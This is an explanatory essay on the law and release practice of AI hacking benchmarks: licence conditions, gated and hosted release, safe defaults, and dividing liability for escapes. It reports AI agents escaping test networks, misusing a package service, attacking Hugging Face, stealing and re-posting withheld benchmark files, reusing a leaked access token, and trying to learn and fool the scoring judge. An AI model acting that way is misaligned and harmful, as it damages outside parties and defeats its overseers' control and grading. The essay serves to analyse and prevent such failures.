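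Responsible-AI licences list forbidden uses instead of a single permitted purpose. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) proposed them as a legally enforceable way for developers to control what others do with their work. By the end of 2023, about 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted one, according to *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024). *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. Responsible-AI licences accounted for 12.1% and conventional open-source licences for 61.5%.

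The usual clauses suit a hacking benchmark badly. Bans on creating or spreading malware were among the most popular choices in an online tool that had generated 308 of these licences. A benchmark that asks a model to write working exploits could breach such a ban whenever the model succeeds, so its author would need a special exception. The 2024 study recommends standard clauses because variations confuse users, but it accepts that some fields need their own.

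### Signed agreements and indemnities

An author can require evaluators to sign an agreement before they receive the files, with or without vetting them. The agreement may include an indemnity, in which the evaluator promises to cover the author's liability to outsiders. Developers and evaluators can make similar promises to each other.

Under an indemnity, if a clinic won $200,000 from the author, the evaluator would have to reimburse the author. The clinic could still sue the author, who would bear the loss if the evaluator went bankrupt. Courts often interpret indemnities narrowly, so the agreement should state clearly that it covers the author's own negligence. It may be hard to get evaluators to sign, because a large developer can build its own tasks instead and many American state universities have no legal power to promise an indemnity. The requirement might therefore mainly turn away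 academic testers.

A signed agreement could also help victims by giving anyone whose systems a test damages the right to enforce the agreement's safety terms. English law lets an outsider enforce a contract term if the contract expressly allows it and identifies the outsider by name or as a member of a class. American courts have a similar rule for people whom the parties intended to benefit. Victims would be considerably better off than under negligence law, because a contract claim can cover purely economic loss. Few evaluators would offer this right voluntarily, but a public body that funds a benchmark could require it.

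### Conditions built into the software

Generality Labs' *ExploitBench* packages 41 tasks from the V8 project under the MIT licence. The program will not start until the operator enters a setting that acknowledges the risk. The model's container has no network connection by default, but the operator can change this. The instructions warn operators not to rely on one of the container's security settings for complete isolation.

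A required acknowledgement is better than a warning in a licence file, because somebody has to enter it before the run can begin. But the operator can copy the line from the instructions without thinking about it, and a script can enter it automatically for every later run. Entering it also does not test whether the network is closed. Anthropic and Irregular both believed that their test network was closed, so their staff would presumably have acknowledged the risk and carried on.

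The program would have been more useful to them if it had tried to open an outside web page and refused to start when the page loaded. Some benchmarks need limited outside access, so the page should be one the agent has no reason to reach. In Wang and colleagues' own runs, for example, agents could install software packages and download tools for building V8, but a proxy blocked everything else.

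This test would have found the open connection at Irregular, but not the unknown flaw in OpenAI's package service. AISI had left its internet connection open on purpose, so it would have had to override the test. Anyone can delete such a test from open-source code, but an evaluator that did so could hardly claim afterwards to have overlooked the danger.

### Whether an author can enforce the terms

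The leading American case on open-source licences is *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). Jacobsen had released model-railway software under the Artistic License, which allowed others to change and share it if they described their changes and kept the licence information. Katzer put some of the files into a commercial product without doing so. The trial court saw this as a breach of contract at most, according to Stanford CIS (2008), a law-school research centre. The appeals court disagreed because the licence granted its rights "provided that" users met the terms. Those words create a condition under California law, as the legal blog Filewrapper explains.

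A user who breaks a licence condition no longer has permission, so any copying infringes copyright. The owner can then seek an injunction and, if the copyright was registered in time, fixed damages without proof of loss. If the broken term is only a promise, the user keeps the permission and is liable only for breach of contract. A contract claim is worth little to an author who gave the work away and lost no money.

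An author cannot turn every safety rule into a licence condition just by wording it as one. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) cites *MDY v. Blizzard*, a 2010 ruling that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the term is connected with the owner's rights under copyright. The case concerned an online game whose terms banned bots. The court held that the ban was only a promise, because using a bot did not infringe the copyright in the game. Running a benchmark on an open network also seems not to infringe copyright, so a ban on it would seem to be only a promise too. An author could probably make it a condition that every copy include safety warnings, because that duty concerns copying.

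The author may also own little of the benchmark. Copyright does not protect facts, such as the existence of a flaw in a particular version of a program. Fluid Attacks' *Data sources* lists the main US vulnerability database as public domain. The Community Data License Agreement, which OpenBMC reproduces, expressly leaves public-domain data unrestricted. The vulnerable programs in ExploitGym belong to other people, and the Linux kernel's licence forbids anyone who redistributes the code from adding restrictions.

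For some tasks, Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write the input that triggers the flaw. American copyright law requires a human author, so perhaps nobody owns those inputs. The team can claim copyright in the software it wrote, its descriptions and perhaps its selection of tasks. An evaluator that rejected the licence terms could rebuild much of the rest from public sources, although making hundreds of old programs run reliably would take a lot of work.

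Authors cannot enforce even a valid condition if they never learn that someone has broken it. McDuff and colleagues found in 2025 that tools for detecting breaches were "severely lacking", and suggested watermarks and other ways of tracing a model's output. But a benchmark runs on the evaluator's private machines and may produce no output that anyone else sees. AgentHarm includes a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that helps developers keep the dataset out of their training data. If a model can repeat the string, its developer has probably trained it on the dataset, but the string cannot show whether someone ran the tasks on an open network. The public learned about the failures of 2026 because evaluators and victims disclosed them.

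### Whether conditions are worth having

A victim who never agreed to the conditions can still use them as evidence in a negligence case, even if the author cannot enforce them. If many authors adopt them, they could help to set a standard of care, as Anthropic's list of practices could. An evaluator that has accepted a written warning about escapes cannot plausibly argue that it had no reason to expect one.

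The same evidence could be used against the author. Including a condition on isolation shows that the author knew the tasks could be dangerous, and a victim might ask why the author kept supplying an evaluator known to ignore it. Leaving the condition out would not be much safer, because anyone who writes a hacking benchmark can now be expected to know about the incidents of 2026.

Licence conditions mostly burden honest users. A university may need weeks of legal review before it can accept unusual terms, while a criminal will ignore them. Conditions on use also conflict with the Open Source Definition, which does not allow a licence to exclude any field of activity. A rule about network isolation excludes no field, but it still limits users' freedom to run the software as they like. Chae and colleagues argue that Apache 2.0 leaves no room for limits on use, because it grants broad rights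 and lists all the conditions on redistribution. They are probably right, although they also cite section 9 as a rule that users need not accept the licence. That section, reproduced on ManualsLib, is about extra warranties.

An author who wants binding conditions therefore needs a different licence. Liquid AI's *LFM License*, for example, takes the text of Apache 2.0 and makes its grants conditional. ExploitGym could adopt such a licence only for new versions, because the rights already granted under Apache 2.0 are irrevocable.

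For a public benchmark, it is usually better to keep the open-source licence and publish the safety conditions as prominent instructions. The instructions would still warn evaluators and help set a standard of care. The author would lose a contract claim, but that claim is hard to enforce and probably worth very little. Binding terms make more sense for a dataset that the author supplies only to a few known evaluators, since the author can ask them for records and refuse to send the next version.

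### Four conditions and how they would work

A short set of conditions, the first two close to what Anthropic now asks of its testers, could read as follows:

1. **Isolation.** Set up the network so that the model can reach only the targets and services on a written list. Before every run, check this from the model's machine.
2. **Monitoring.** Watch for actions outside the list while the model is running. Make sure an alert either stops the run or reaches someone who can stop it immediately.
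3. **Stopping.** If the model goes outside the list or misuses a service on it, stop all runs. Restart only when someone outside the test team has accepted a written explanation of how and why it happened.
4. **Notice.** Tell the owner of an affected system within 24 hours of finding out, and the benchmark's author within seven days. Include these conditions with every copy you pass on.

In the 2026 incidents, Irregular's open network would have breached the first condition. AISI could have complied only by listing the sites its agents needed, which would have ended their open access to the internet. OpenAI could argue that it had complied, because it had set up its network to block the internet and tested it. Requiring evaluators to guarantee isolation absolutely would remove that argument, but they would then break their contracts whenever a model escaped through an unknown flaw, and few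 would accept that.

AISI would have breached the monitoring condition, since its general security system did not monitor for actions outside the test's scope. OpenAI's alert on 27 June reached people who could stop the run, so OpenAI's decision to continue falls under the third condition instead.

The words "misuses a service on it" are necessary because OpenAI's agents were allowed to use the package service, so a rule that covered only unlisted systems would not have applied when they misused it. With those words, the condition would have required OpenAI to stop on 27 June. The requirement to explain why the misuse happened would have mattered on 7 July, when OpenAI knew how the agents had taken over the service but not why.

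An author who learned of such a breach could end the licence, and further copying might then infringe the author's copyright. The licence for Exegol, a hacking toolkit, ends immediately when a user breaks its restrictions. But ending a licence would not take back the files the evaluator already has, or compensate anyone.

OpenAI would have met the 24-hour limit for notifying Hugging Face, which it contacted on the day it found the stolen credentials. Anthropic would have missed the limit, because it first tried to contact the victims three days after finding the runs. Even prompt notice would have come late for the organisation attacked in April, because the limit starts only when the evaluator discovers the attack. The duty to pass on a copy of the conditions is the easiest to enforce through copyright, but breaching it is the least likely to harm an outsider.

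## How offensive datasets are released

A benchmark author who cannot enforce a licence can still choose which files to release and what the software's default settings are. Withholding files can keep them from criminals, and safe defaults protect outsiders even if the evaluator never reads the instructions. But withholding tasks also prevents other researchers from checking them, and some precautions distort the benchmark's results.

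### Four ways to release a benchmark

The most open choice is to publish everything, including the solutions. Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks from past security competitions, was released this way, and OpenTrain's *Cybench* lists the code's licence as Apache 2.0. Withholding the solutions would have protected little, because competitors often post their own after a contest.

Other authors publish the tasks and hold back the solutions. CVE-Bench has 40 tasks built on real flaws in web applications. Its installation guide, *CVE Bench*, includes one worked exploit, but the benchmark's authors do not plan to release them all because models might learn them in training. They have published their graders, the programs that decide whether an attack succeeded, so an evaluator can score a run without seeing an exploit. sunblaze-ucb, the Berkeley group behind CyberGym, likewise lets anyone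 download the tasks, about 240 gigabytes of data, and the grading server, which evaluators run themselves.

Withholding solutions denies criminals a ready-made attack and keeps scores meaningful for longer, but an author cannot stop other people from publishing their own. In *ExploitGym Complete Answers*, a Hugging Face user, shirman, claims to provide answers to all 869 tasks in the benchmark's public release. This is hard to believe, because OpenAI found in August that no model had ever solved 198 of the original 898 tasks. Huang reports that the release leaves out 29 tasks, and even if all of those were unsolved, 169 unsolved tasks would remain. But the file could spoil scores even if only some of its answers are correct, and ExploitGym's authors have no rights over exploits that somebody else wrote.

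With gated release, the author supplies the files only to applicants who pass a check or accept conditions. Some gates are very light. Visitors to *CyberBioBench-100*, a small set of defensive security tasks, must log in, share their contact details and accept the conditions. The dataset contains no exploit payloads, so there is little to restrict. WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and computer attacks, restricted only part of its release. The questions were published, but researchers were asked to apply for a collection of biology texts, which developers can use to train a model to forget dangerous knowledge.

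Gating a dataset offers little protection against an AI agent if every request is approved automatically. Wijk and colleagues report that, before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents tried to create accounts there and requested access to private datasets. A person reviewing each request might have rejected them, but manual review takes time, and any approved user can repost the files. The most dependable benefit of gating may be the list of users, which lets the dataset's author alert all of them when a task turns out to be broken.

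An author can also keep the tasks private and run the test as a service. Irregular and AISI do this with tasks they wrote. The Virology Capabilities Test is between a gated dataset and a service. Its authors keep its 322 questions about practical laboratory problems private but share them with selected developers and researchers.

A hosted service keeps strangers from copying the tasks and lets the author correct a defect for everyone at once. But the author then has to run the evaluations and contain the models. A developer must also trust the author with an unreleased model whose safeguards are off, which few companies would do for a university group. Mistakes also spread further, as they did at Irregular.

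The server itself can become a target. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company's agents attacked Hugging Face from a copy of CyberGym that a Modal customer had put online without requiring a login.

| Release | What it helps prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Everything open (Cybench) | Theft of answers, since anyone can read them | Models learn the answers, and criminals can use them |
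| Tasks open, solutions withheld (CVE-Bench) | Ready-made attacks and memorised answers | The solutions become worth stealing |
| Gated (part of WMDP) | Casual misuse | Delays for honest users, and one of them can leak the files |
| Hosted (AISI, Irregular) | Copying of the tasks | The author must contain the models and defend the server |

### Marker strings, removed detail and delay

Developers train models on much of the public web's text, so a published benchmark can easily end up in the training data. Many authors therefore add a canary string like the one in AgentHarm. Developers search their training data for the string and remove every file that contains it. BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests from 2022, helped make canary strings common.

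This works only if the developer searches for the string, and it fails when someone copies a task into a blog post without the string. It also doesn't stop an agent with internet access from looking up the answer during the test.

Memorised answers can make a benchmark useless. MEXC's *OpenAI Abandons SWE-bench Verified After Finding 59% of Failed Tests Were Flawed* reports that OpenAI stopped publishing scores on this popular coding benchmark in February 2026, after finding evidence that all the major frontier models had been trained on its solutions. Suppose a model can solve a share p of the tasks unaided and has memorised the answers to a share c. If the memorised tasks are no easier than the others, it will score c + (1 − c)p. For example, a model that can solve 30% unaided and has memorised half the answers will score 65%.

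In a test of dangerous abilities, scoring a model too high is a safer error than scoring it too low, because the developer will add unnecessary safeguards. But an inflated score also leaves the developer unable to tell whether its next model is more dangerous than the last.

Removing hazardous detail weakens measurement more in biology than in hacking. WMDP left out questions judged too sensitive and asked about related knowledge instead, so a high score is only indirect evidence that a model could help someone build a weapon. ExploitGym loses much less by leaving out finished exploits, because it tests whether a model can write them.

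Authors can also wait to release material until a flaw is no longer dangerous. Wang and colleagues included only flaws that the software's developers had already patched. They promise that if their tests reveal a new flaw, they will withhold the material until a patch is available or 90 days have passed. A run can reveal new flaws even when nobody is looking for them. sunblaze-ucb found that agents told to reproduce one flaw in CyberGym could trigger a different one by accident.

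The drawback of waiting is that the longer a flaw has been public, the more likely it is to be in a model's training data. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, GPT-5.4 turned a browser-engine crash into a working exploit. The result is more convincing because the crash report dates from October 2025, after the model's training data ended. An author who waited a year to publish every flaw would have few examples like this.

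### When withheld answers are worth stealing

Withholding a benchmark's answers protects its scores only while the model being tested cannot reach them. In its account of the July attack, quoted by Schneier, Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets. Their names and files suggested a connection to ExploitGym or CyberGym. Hugging Face had not written or run the test, but it stored material that the agents treated as potentially useful.

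OpenAI had an earlier sign of this behaviour on 13 May, when an agent in training could not find a protein database file it needed. OpenAI says the agent searched Hugging Face because it reasoned that the exercise might have come from there. In July, the agents downloaded a private 16-megabyte CyberGym archive and put an encrypted copy in a public dataset, which shows that theft can spread withheld material well beyond whoever took it.

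If Wijk and colleagues are right that the agents were mainly trying to learn how ExploitGym's judge checked their work, any hidden part of the scoring can be a target for theft, including the judge's instructions and the records of other runs. Agents may also look for material that doesn't exist. Wang and colleagues had stated in their paper that they lacked exploits for every task, but agents that had read the paper still attacked Hugging Face in search of clues. Storing no answers therefore protects the companies that host the benchmark only if the agents believe that none are stored.

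Publishing the answers would remove the reason to steal them, but it would also give criminals hundreds of working exploits and let models memorise them. ExploitGym's judge is supposed to reject a run that only reproduces a known public exploit, which would partly protect the score. But an agent that had the answer would then have a reason to disguise its source, as OpenAI's agents were trying to do when they attacked Hugging Face.

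Generating a new flag for each run is a much easier protection. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between automated hacking systems that the US defence research agency DARPA held in 2016, each program's memory contained 4,096 bytes of secret data. The organisers' guide, *Submitting a Challenge Binary*, specifies that the data were random and new for every connection. A flag stolen from one run therefore doesn't work in another, and nobody can calculate it from the published code, as OpenAI's agents did with ExploitGym's default setting. The target is just as hard to attack as before, so the measurement is unaffected. But an agent that steals a working exploit can still run it and collect the new flag.

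A grader can sometimes work without a stored solution by checking what an attack achieves. CyberGym's grader runs the agent's input on both the flawed and repaired versions of a program. If the input crashes only the flawed version, it has very probably triggered the right flaw.

The disadvantage is that results measure skill imperfectly. AI Engineer (2026), discussing a talk by the security researcher David Brumley, explains that a grader that accepts any crash can reward an agent for repeatedly finding the same easy flaw. A grader built around one intended answer may give no credit for a different, valid flaw. ExploitGym addressed this by using a judge to review how the agent got the flag, but that gave the agents a second check to beat.

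Publishing the judge's instructions and scoring flags captured by another route separately could reduce the pressure. An agent that gets some credit for openly taking another route has less incentive to hide it. But publishing the instructions also makes the judge easier to fool, so a person would need to check a sample of the runs.

Another problem with keeping no solutions is that the author cannot prove a task is solvable. This is serious, because impossible tasks were a large part of what went wrong in July. The best compromise is probably to solve each task once, publish that somebody has solved it, and keep the exploit on a disk that is not connected to any network. Deleting the exploit would be slightly safer, but the author needs it to retest the task when the software around it changes.

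### Safe defaults

The most important default is a network that stays off until the evaluator turns it on. ExploitBench's test containers already work this way, although the host machine still needs the internet to contact the model and download the tasks, according to the instructions in Generality Labs' *exploitbench-eval*. With this default, the models at Irregular could not have reached real companies by accident, but AISI would have turned the network on anyway.

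OpenAI's agents had no direct connection either, and they escaped through the service that supplied software packages. An author could instead include the packages with each task, but this would add to downloads that are already huge. The files for ExploitBench take up about 70 gigabytes per flaw, according to SourcePulse's *exploitbench by exploitbench*, and CyberGym's full server data about 10 terabytes. Agents would also lack any tool the author had not thought to include.

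Each task should also come with an explicit list of the machines the agent may contact. The software can use this list to configure the firewall, write the prompt and set what the monitor flags. Using a single list would have made the mismatch between prompt and network in Anthropic's tests at Irregular much less likely. CyberGym already does part of this with a proxy that lets agents reach only approved domains (SourcePulse's *cybergym by sunblaze-ucb*). But an agent can still get around a list enforced by a firewall if it can misuse a permitted service, as OpenAI's agents did.

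Proving that each task is solvable would have addressed a different cause of the July attack, the unsolved tasks that dominated the agents' message board. BountyBench's *Bug Bounty Setup Guide* tells contributors to add a flaw only after they have reproduced the exploit. But BountyBench has only 40 tasks, and doing the same for 898 would take a lot of work. Errors are common even in widely used benchmarks. OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified and found broken tests in nearly 60% of those its models had failed, according to MEXC.

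Deleting every unproven task would distort the results. If ExploitGym dropped the 198 unsolved tasks, GPT-5.5's 120 successes would rise from 13.4% of the total to 17.1% without any change in the model. The benchmark would also have fewer hard tasks for measuring stronger models. It would be better to put the unproven tasks in a separate set and let an agent report, without losing marks, that a task seems impossible. That reporting option would also have given the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 a way to stop when it could not abort its task at Irregular. But it would not have stopped the AISI agents that already had everything they needed, and no benchmark author could have fixed the impossible spreadsheet task in OpenAI's training.

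Fictional companies need domain names that nobody can register. RFC 2606, an internet standards document from 1999, reserves all names ending in .test, .example, .invalid or .localhost. An invented bank could use northbank.test, which the evaluator's own name server would direct to the target machine. If the agent reached the public internet by mistake, the name would not lead to any machine. RFC 2606 also reserves example.com, but that address has a real website, so it is a poor choice for a hacking target.

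A reserved domain name would have prevented the collision behind four of the six runs that Anthropic found in July, and the similar one involving an OpenAI model. It would also have removed the risk that someone registers a matching domain after the author has written the task, which Irregular mentioned. It would not have stopped Claude Mythos 5 from publishing a malicious package, or Anthropic's research model from scanning outside targets. A model that cannot reach northbank.test might also search for the company by name and find a real company with that name.

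The .test ending also shows that the company is fictional, which may change how the model behaves. An author who needs a realistic domain name can register one and keep it for as long as anyone uses the task. This costs a few dollars a year, but if the author forgets to renew the name, a stranger can buy it.

CyberGym's grading server should also have safer defaults. Operators who follow the published instructions start it in a mode that accepts connections from any machine that can reach it, and they use a ready-made key for checking results. This setup is convenient on a closed network, but it is dangerous if the server is public. The server should accept only local connections unless the operator changes the setting, and it should create a new key for each installation. OpenAI does not say how the copy on Modal was set up, so these changes might not have protected it.

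Finally, evaluators need somewhere to report defects. ExploitBench gives an email address for academic researchers and model providers. OpenAI published its count of unsolved tasks only after the attack, and ExploitGym might have labeled them if they had been reported earlier. But a company may not want to reveal which tasks its unreleased models fail, so a contact address alone would probably have made no difference in July.

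### Conference rules and the case for openness

Academic conferences can require precautions that authors would not otherwise take. CyberGym appeared at ICLR 2026 and ExploitGym at NeurIPS 2026, two of the main machine-learning conferences. In a checklist, NeurIPS asks authors whether they describe safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, such as usage rules or restricted access. A paper can still be accepted if its author answers "no" with a good reason. ICLR has a code of ethics and invites authors to add an ethics statement. USENIX Security, a leading computer-security conference, is stricter and requires a discussion of ethics in every paper. It also expects authors to share their materials or explain why they cannot.

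Some of these rules favour openness. In the NeurIPS datasets track, reviewers should be able to get the data without asking the authors personally, so an author who wants to vet every user has to make special arrangements.

The rules also focus more on misuse than on accidents. In their ethics statement, Wang and colleagues discuss attackers, patches and the disclosure of new flaws. They describe the experiments as controlled and containerised, but do not consider what might happen to outsiders if a model got out. Their network restrictions appear in a technical appendix. This was understandable in May 2026, but conferences could now require hacking benchmark papers to state what a model can reach under the default settings and which tasks have a known solution. Reviewers could check both fairly easily.

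Releasing a benchmark publicly also has practical benefits for safety. People other than its author can find its defects, as OpenAI did when it counted ExploitGym's unsolved tasks. A small laboratory can test its own model without persuading someone to grant access or paying for a hosted service, although storage can be a problem. CyberGym's server data takes up 10 terabytes, so CyberGym offers a ten-task subset for people who cannot store it all. Software makers can also repair the flaws that benchmark runs uncover.

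Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, continued to argue for openness after the attack. In a statement that OpenAI published, he predicted that AI safety would be solved "in the open, collaboratively", with every defender having broad access to AI. His company's business is sharing models and datasets, so he has an interest in saying this. But the events of July support him on one point, because restricting access to ExploitGym would not have kept it from OpenAI, whose employees co-wrote the paper. Restrictions protect against malicious strangers, and none of the incidents disclosed in 2026 involved a stranger misusing a published benchmark.

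For hacking benchmarks built on patched flaws, the best choice seems to be publishing the tasks and graders but withholding finished exploits. The danger of publishing them falls as more users install the patches. Nobody can patch the human body against a virus in the same way, so there is a much stronger reason to keep the Virology Capabilities Test's questions private indefinitely.

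## How to divide responsibility among author, evaluator and developer

OpenAI reports that during AISI's July test, GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub access token that another laboratory's agent had left where anyone could find it. Both developers had let AISI switch off their filters, and AISI had given the agents internet access. If a bystander had lost money, each of the three organisations could have said that the other two had done more to cause the loss.

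### The problem of many hands

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote that so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. He called this the problem of many hands. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds the same problem in AI, because responsibility, control and knowledge are spread among companies and none of them sees the whole risk.

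If the author could have prevented a break-in by choosing another company name, and the evaluator could have prevented it by closing the network, then each of them caused the whole loss. Only the compensation has to add up to 100%, because the victim cannot collect more than it lost. People who excuse themselves by saying their part was small often wrongly assume that causation must be divided the same way.

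*Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites a suggestion that companies may deliberately involve many parties in AI supply chains. There is no evidence that this happened in the 2026 tests, and Anthropic gives a better reason for using outside partners: they offer more varied test environments than it could build alone. But a developer may benefit from confusion over who is responsible even if it didn't plan it. The problem hardly arises in OpenAI's own July run, where one company did nearly everything.

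### Four principles for dividing a loss

An invented case, loosely based on the tests at Irregular, makes the principles easier to compare. A benchmark author writes a task about breaking into a fictional firm and gives the firm a real company's name. The evaluator leaves the test network open to the internet. The developer has disabled the model's safeguards and told it in the prompt that there is no internet access. The model breaks into the real company and destroys its records, and the company loses $1,000,000.

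The most natural way to start is to divide responsibility by control over the danger. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) would divide an AI system into layers, from the computers it runs on to the records of its conduct, and make whoever controls a layer liable for failures in it. The evaluator controls the network and can stop the run, so it would bear most of the loss. The developer controls the model and decides who may test it. OpenAI, for instance, arranged outside tests of GPT-5 for hacking ability and other risks, and supplied early versions of the model. The author controls the task only until somebody downloads it.

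Some failures involve more than one layer, however. In the invented case, the developer was responsible for writing the prompt and the evaluator for closing the network, and the prompt would have been harmless if the network had been closed. A party may also have less control than it seems to. An evaluator cannot monitor a model's reasoning if the developer will not let it see that reasoning, and it would be unfair to blame the evaluator for not monitoring it.

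Dividing responsibility by degree of fault means comparing how far each party fell short of reasonable care. This often gives the same result as dividing it by control, but not always. Suppose a developer knows that its model escaped from an earlier test and doesn't tell the evaluator, which then makes an ordinary mistake in its firewall settings. The developer is more at fault, even though the evaluator controlled the network. Yao would use the log of an agent's session as the main evidence of where the agent departed from its authorised task. A log is good evidence of what the agent did and what its instructions were, but a court would need staff emails to find out what the developer knew.

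In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi instead proposed putting the loss on whoever could have avoided the accident at the lowest cost, even if that person did nothing wrong. When the accident happens because a benchmark's fictional company shares a real company's name, that person is the author, who can use a reserved domain name for free and so protect outsiders in every later run. If 50 evaluators checked the names instead, they would each spend an hour on the same work. But a network check also takes little effort and prevents many accidents unrelated to names, so the answer depends on how broadly one defines the accident.

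*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* argues that regulation works best when the single party most capable of preventing a harm bears full responsibility for it. This would be simple for victims. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), drawing on the economist Steven Shavell, points out that when several parties could each reduce a risk, any that faces no liability will spend too little on doing so. If the evaluator alone had to pay, the developer would have less reason to check its prompt. The evaluator could address that in its contract with the developer, but it usually has no negotiated contract with the author of a free benchmark.

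A fourth answer is that the developer should pay most, because it profits from selling the models and has the most money. Justice Roger Traynor argued similarly in *Escola v. Coca-Cola* (1944), after a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand, that a manufacturer can insure against such injuries and spread the cost among the public. *Governing AI Agents* likewise suggests considering each party's ability to prevent harm and its resources for repairing it. The paper recommends this over dividing responsibility by blame because companies could point to an agent's autonomy to escape blame. That reason is now weaker in California, which has since ruled out autonomy as a standalone defence.

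| Principle | Author | Evaluator | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the danger | Little after release | Most | Some, through the model and the prompt |
| Degree of fault | Careless choice of name | Left out an elementary check | Made a false statement without checking it |
| Lowest cost of prevention | Cheapest for this accident | Cheapest for escapes in general | Cheap, but less certain to work |
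| Benefit and ability to pay | Least | Some | Most |

The principles conflict less if each is used for a different purpose. Control and the cost of prevention help to decide which precautions a party should have taken. Its share of responsibility should then depend on how badly it failed to take them. Ability to pay should matter only when a party cannot cover its share, because a developer's wealth does not show that it was careless. American courts take a similar view and often keep evidence of wealth from a jury deciding who was at fault.

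Suppose a court in the invented case finds the author 10% at fault, the evaluator 60% and the developer 30%. The developer's main fault was the false prompt. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did at Irregular, so disabling them was also a cause of the harm. But this adds little to the developer's share, because a capability test needs the safeguards off. No formula produces these percentages, and another court might reasonably choose 5%, 50% and 45%.

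### Who pays under each rule

Under several liability, also called proportionate liability, each defendant owes only its own share. The author would owe the company $100,000, the evaluator $600,000 and the developer $300,000.

Under joint and several liability, the company can collect the whole $1,000,000 from any one of them. It would probably choose the developer, which is rich and easy to find. The developer could then claim contribution, meaning the amount it paid above its own share, and recover $600,000 from the evaluator and $100,000 from the author. Each party ends up paying what it would under several liability, but the developer has to collect from the others and bears the risk that they cannot pay.

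Many American states compromise by applying joint and several liability only to a defendant whose share of responsibility passes a threshold, often half. The evaluator would then owe up to $1,000,000 and the others only their own shares. California keeps joint and several liability for economic losses but drops it for losses such as distress. The harm from a break-in is nearly all economic, so in a California negligence case the company could normally collect everything from one defendant. English courts also allow this, and they set each party's contribution at what is just and equitable given its responsibility.

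The choice of rule matters most if the evaluator is insolvent. Under several liability the company receives $400,000 and loses the rest. The threshold rule gives the same result, because the only defendant above the threshold has no money. Under joint and several liability the company still receives the full amount, and the author and developer have to divide the evaluator's $600,000 share between them.

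*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that American law usually divides an unpaid share among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault. In one Californian case, remaining shares of 10% and 40% became 20% and 80%. By the same method, the benchmark author's 10% and the developer's 30% become 25% and 75%, so the author pays $250,000 and the developer $750,000. This is hard on the author, who had no say in who ran the test. It would be fairer for the developer to cover the whole unpaid share, bringing its total to $900,000, because it chose the evaluator and could have asked whether the evaluator was insured.

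If everyone can pay and the developer has promised to indemnify the evaluator, the developer covers the evaluator's $600,000 as well as its own $300,000, for a total of $900,000. The author still pays $100,000.

| Situation | Company receives | Author pays | Evaluator pays | Developer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone can pay, under any of the rules | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | $600,000 | $300,000 |
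| Evaluator insolvent, several liability | $400,000 | $100,000 | $0 | $300,000 |
| Evaluator insolvent, joint and several liability only above half | $400,000 | $100,000 | $0 | $300,000 |
| Evaluator insolvent, joint and several liability | $1,000,000 | $250,000 | $0 | $750,000 |
| Everyone can pay, developer indemnifies evaluator | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | $0 | $900,000 |

An indemnity helps the victim less if the evaluator is insolvent, and how much less depends largely on its wording. Under Californian law, a promise to cover liability falls due once the evaluator is liable, but a promise to cover loss falls due only after the evaluator has paid. An insolvent evaluator may never pay, so a developer that promised to cover loss might never owe anything. If the developer promised to cover liability, its $600,000 may still go into a pool that the victim has to share with the evaluator's other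 creditors.

Comparative fault lowers the award if the victim was careless too. Anthropic says its models got into real companies by basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords and services that did not require a login. If a court found the hacked company 20% at fault, the company could recover at most $800,000, and the defendants' shares would shrink to 8%, 48% and 24%. The evaluator's 48% is below half, so under the threshold rule no defendant would owe more than its own share. If the evaluator were also insolvent, the company would get $320,000. A few states still follow the older rule of contributory negligence, under which the company would get nothing.

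### How reliable the percentages are

In a jury trial, jurors usually decide each party's share of the fault, and they may want to blame the model, which cannot pay damages. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to divide the fault for fictional accidents involving generative AI among the victim, the company that deployed the system, its user and the system itself. Of the 190 whose answers passed a check on the facts, 36% gave the system some of the fault. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked the participants to divide the fault again.

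When the system was excluded from blame, the company that deployed it often did not take over all of its share. In 71 of 97 such judgments, the victim or the user ended up with noticeably more fault. Part of this increase is arithmetic, because removing one party raises the percentages of all the others. After allowing for that, the experimenters still found a shift towards the victim or the user in 26 of 95 judgments. One participant had assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the system. With the system excluded, the victim's share rose to 25% and the company's fell to 30%.

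None of the accidents was a hacking test or involved a benchmark author, so the figures are only a rough guide. Still, a company with a weak password should expect a defendant to encourage jurors to shift blame to it in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. This would protect a victim when jurors shift blame from one defendant to another, but not when they shift it to the victim.

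*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) objects that when many companies contribute to an AI system, it is difficult to prove each one's proportion under joint and several liability. This difficulty falls mainly on the defendants, because a victim that can collect the whole loss from one of them has less need to prove exact shares than it would under several liability. The paper's own model is the American superfund law on cleaning up polluted sites, which requires a party that contributed to prove that it owes less. A similar rule would suit hacking tests. Once a victim had shown that a careless test caused its loss, the evaluator and the developer would have to prove their shares, since they have the logs and the emails.

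### Changing the facts

If the developer runs the test itself, as OpenAI did in July, its share in the invented case is 90%, or $900,000. The harmed company can no longer lose $600,000 because a small testing firm went bankrupt. Combining shares can also take a defendant over the threshold for joint and several liability. Nguyen and colleagues describe *Spencer v. Johnson*, in which a jury found an employee 19% at fault and the employer 45%. The Pennsylvania court added the two, and the total of 64% passed the state's 60% threshold.

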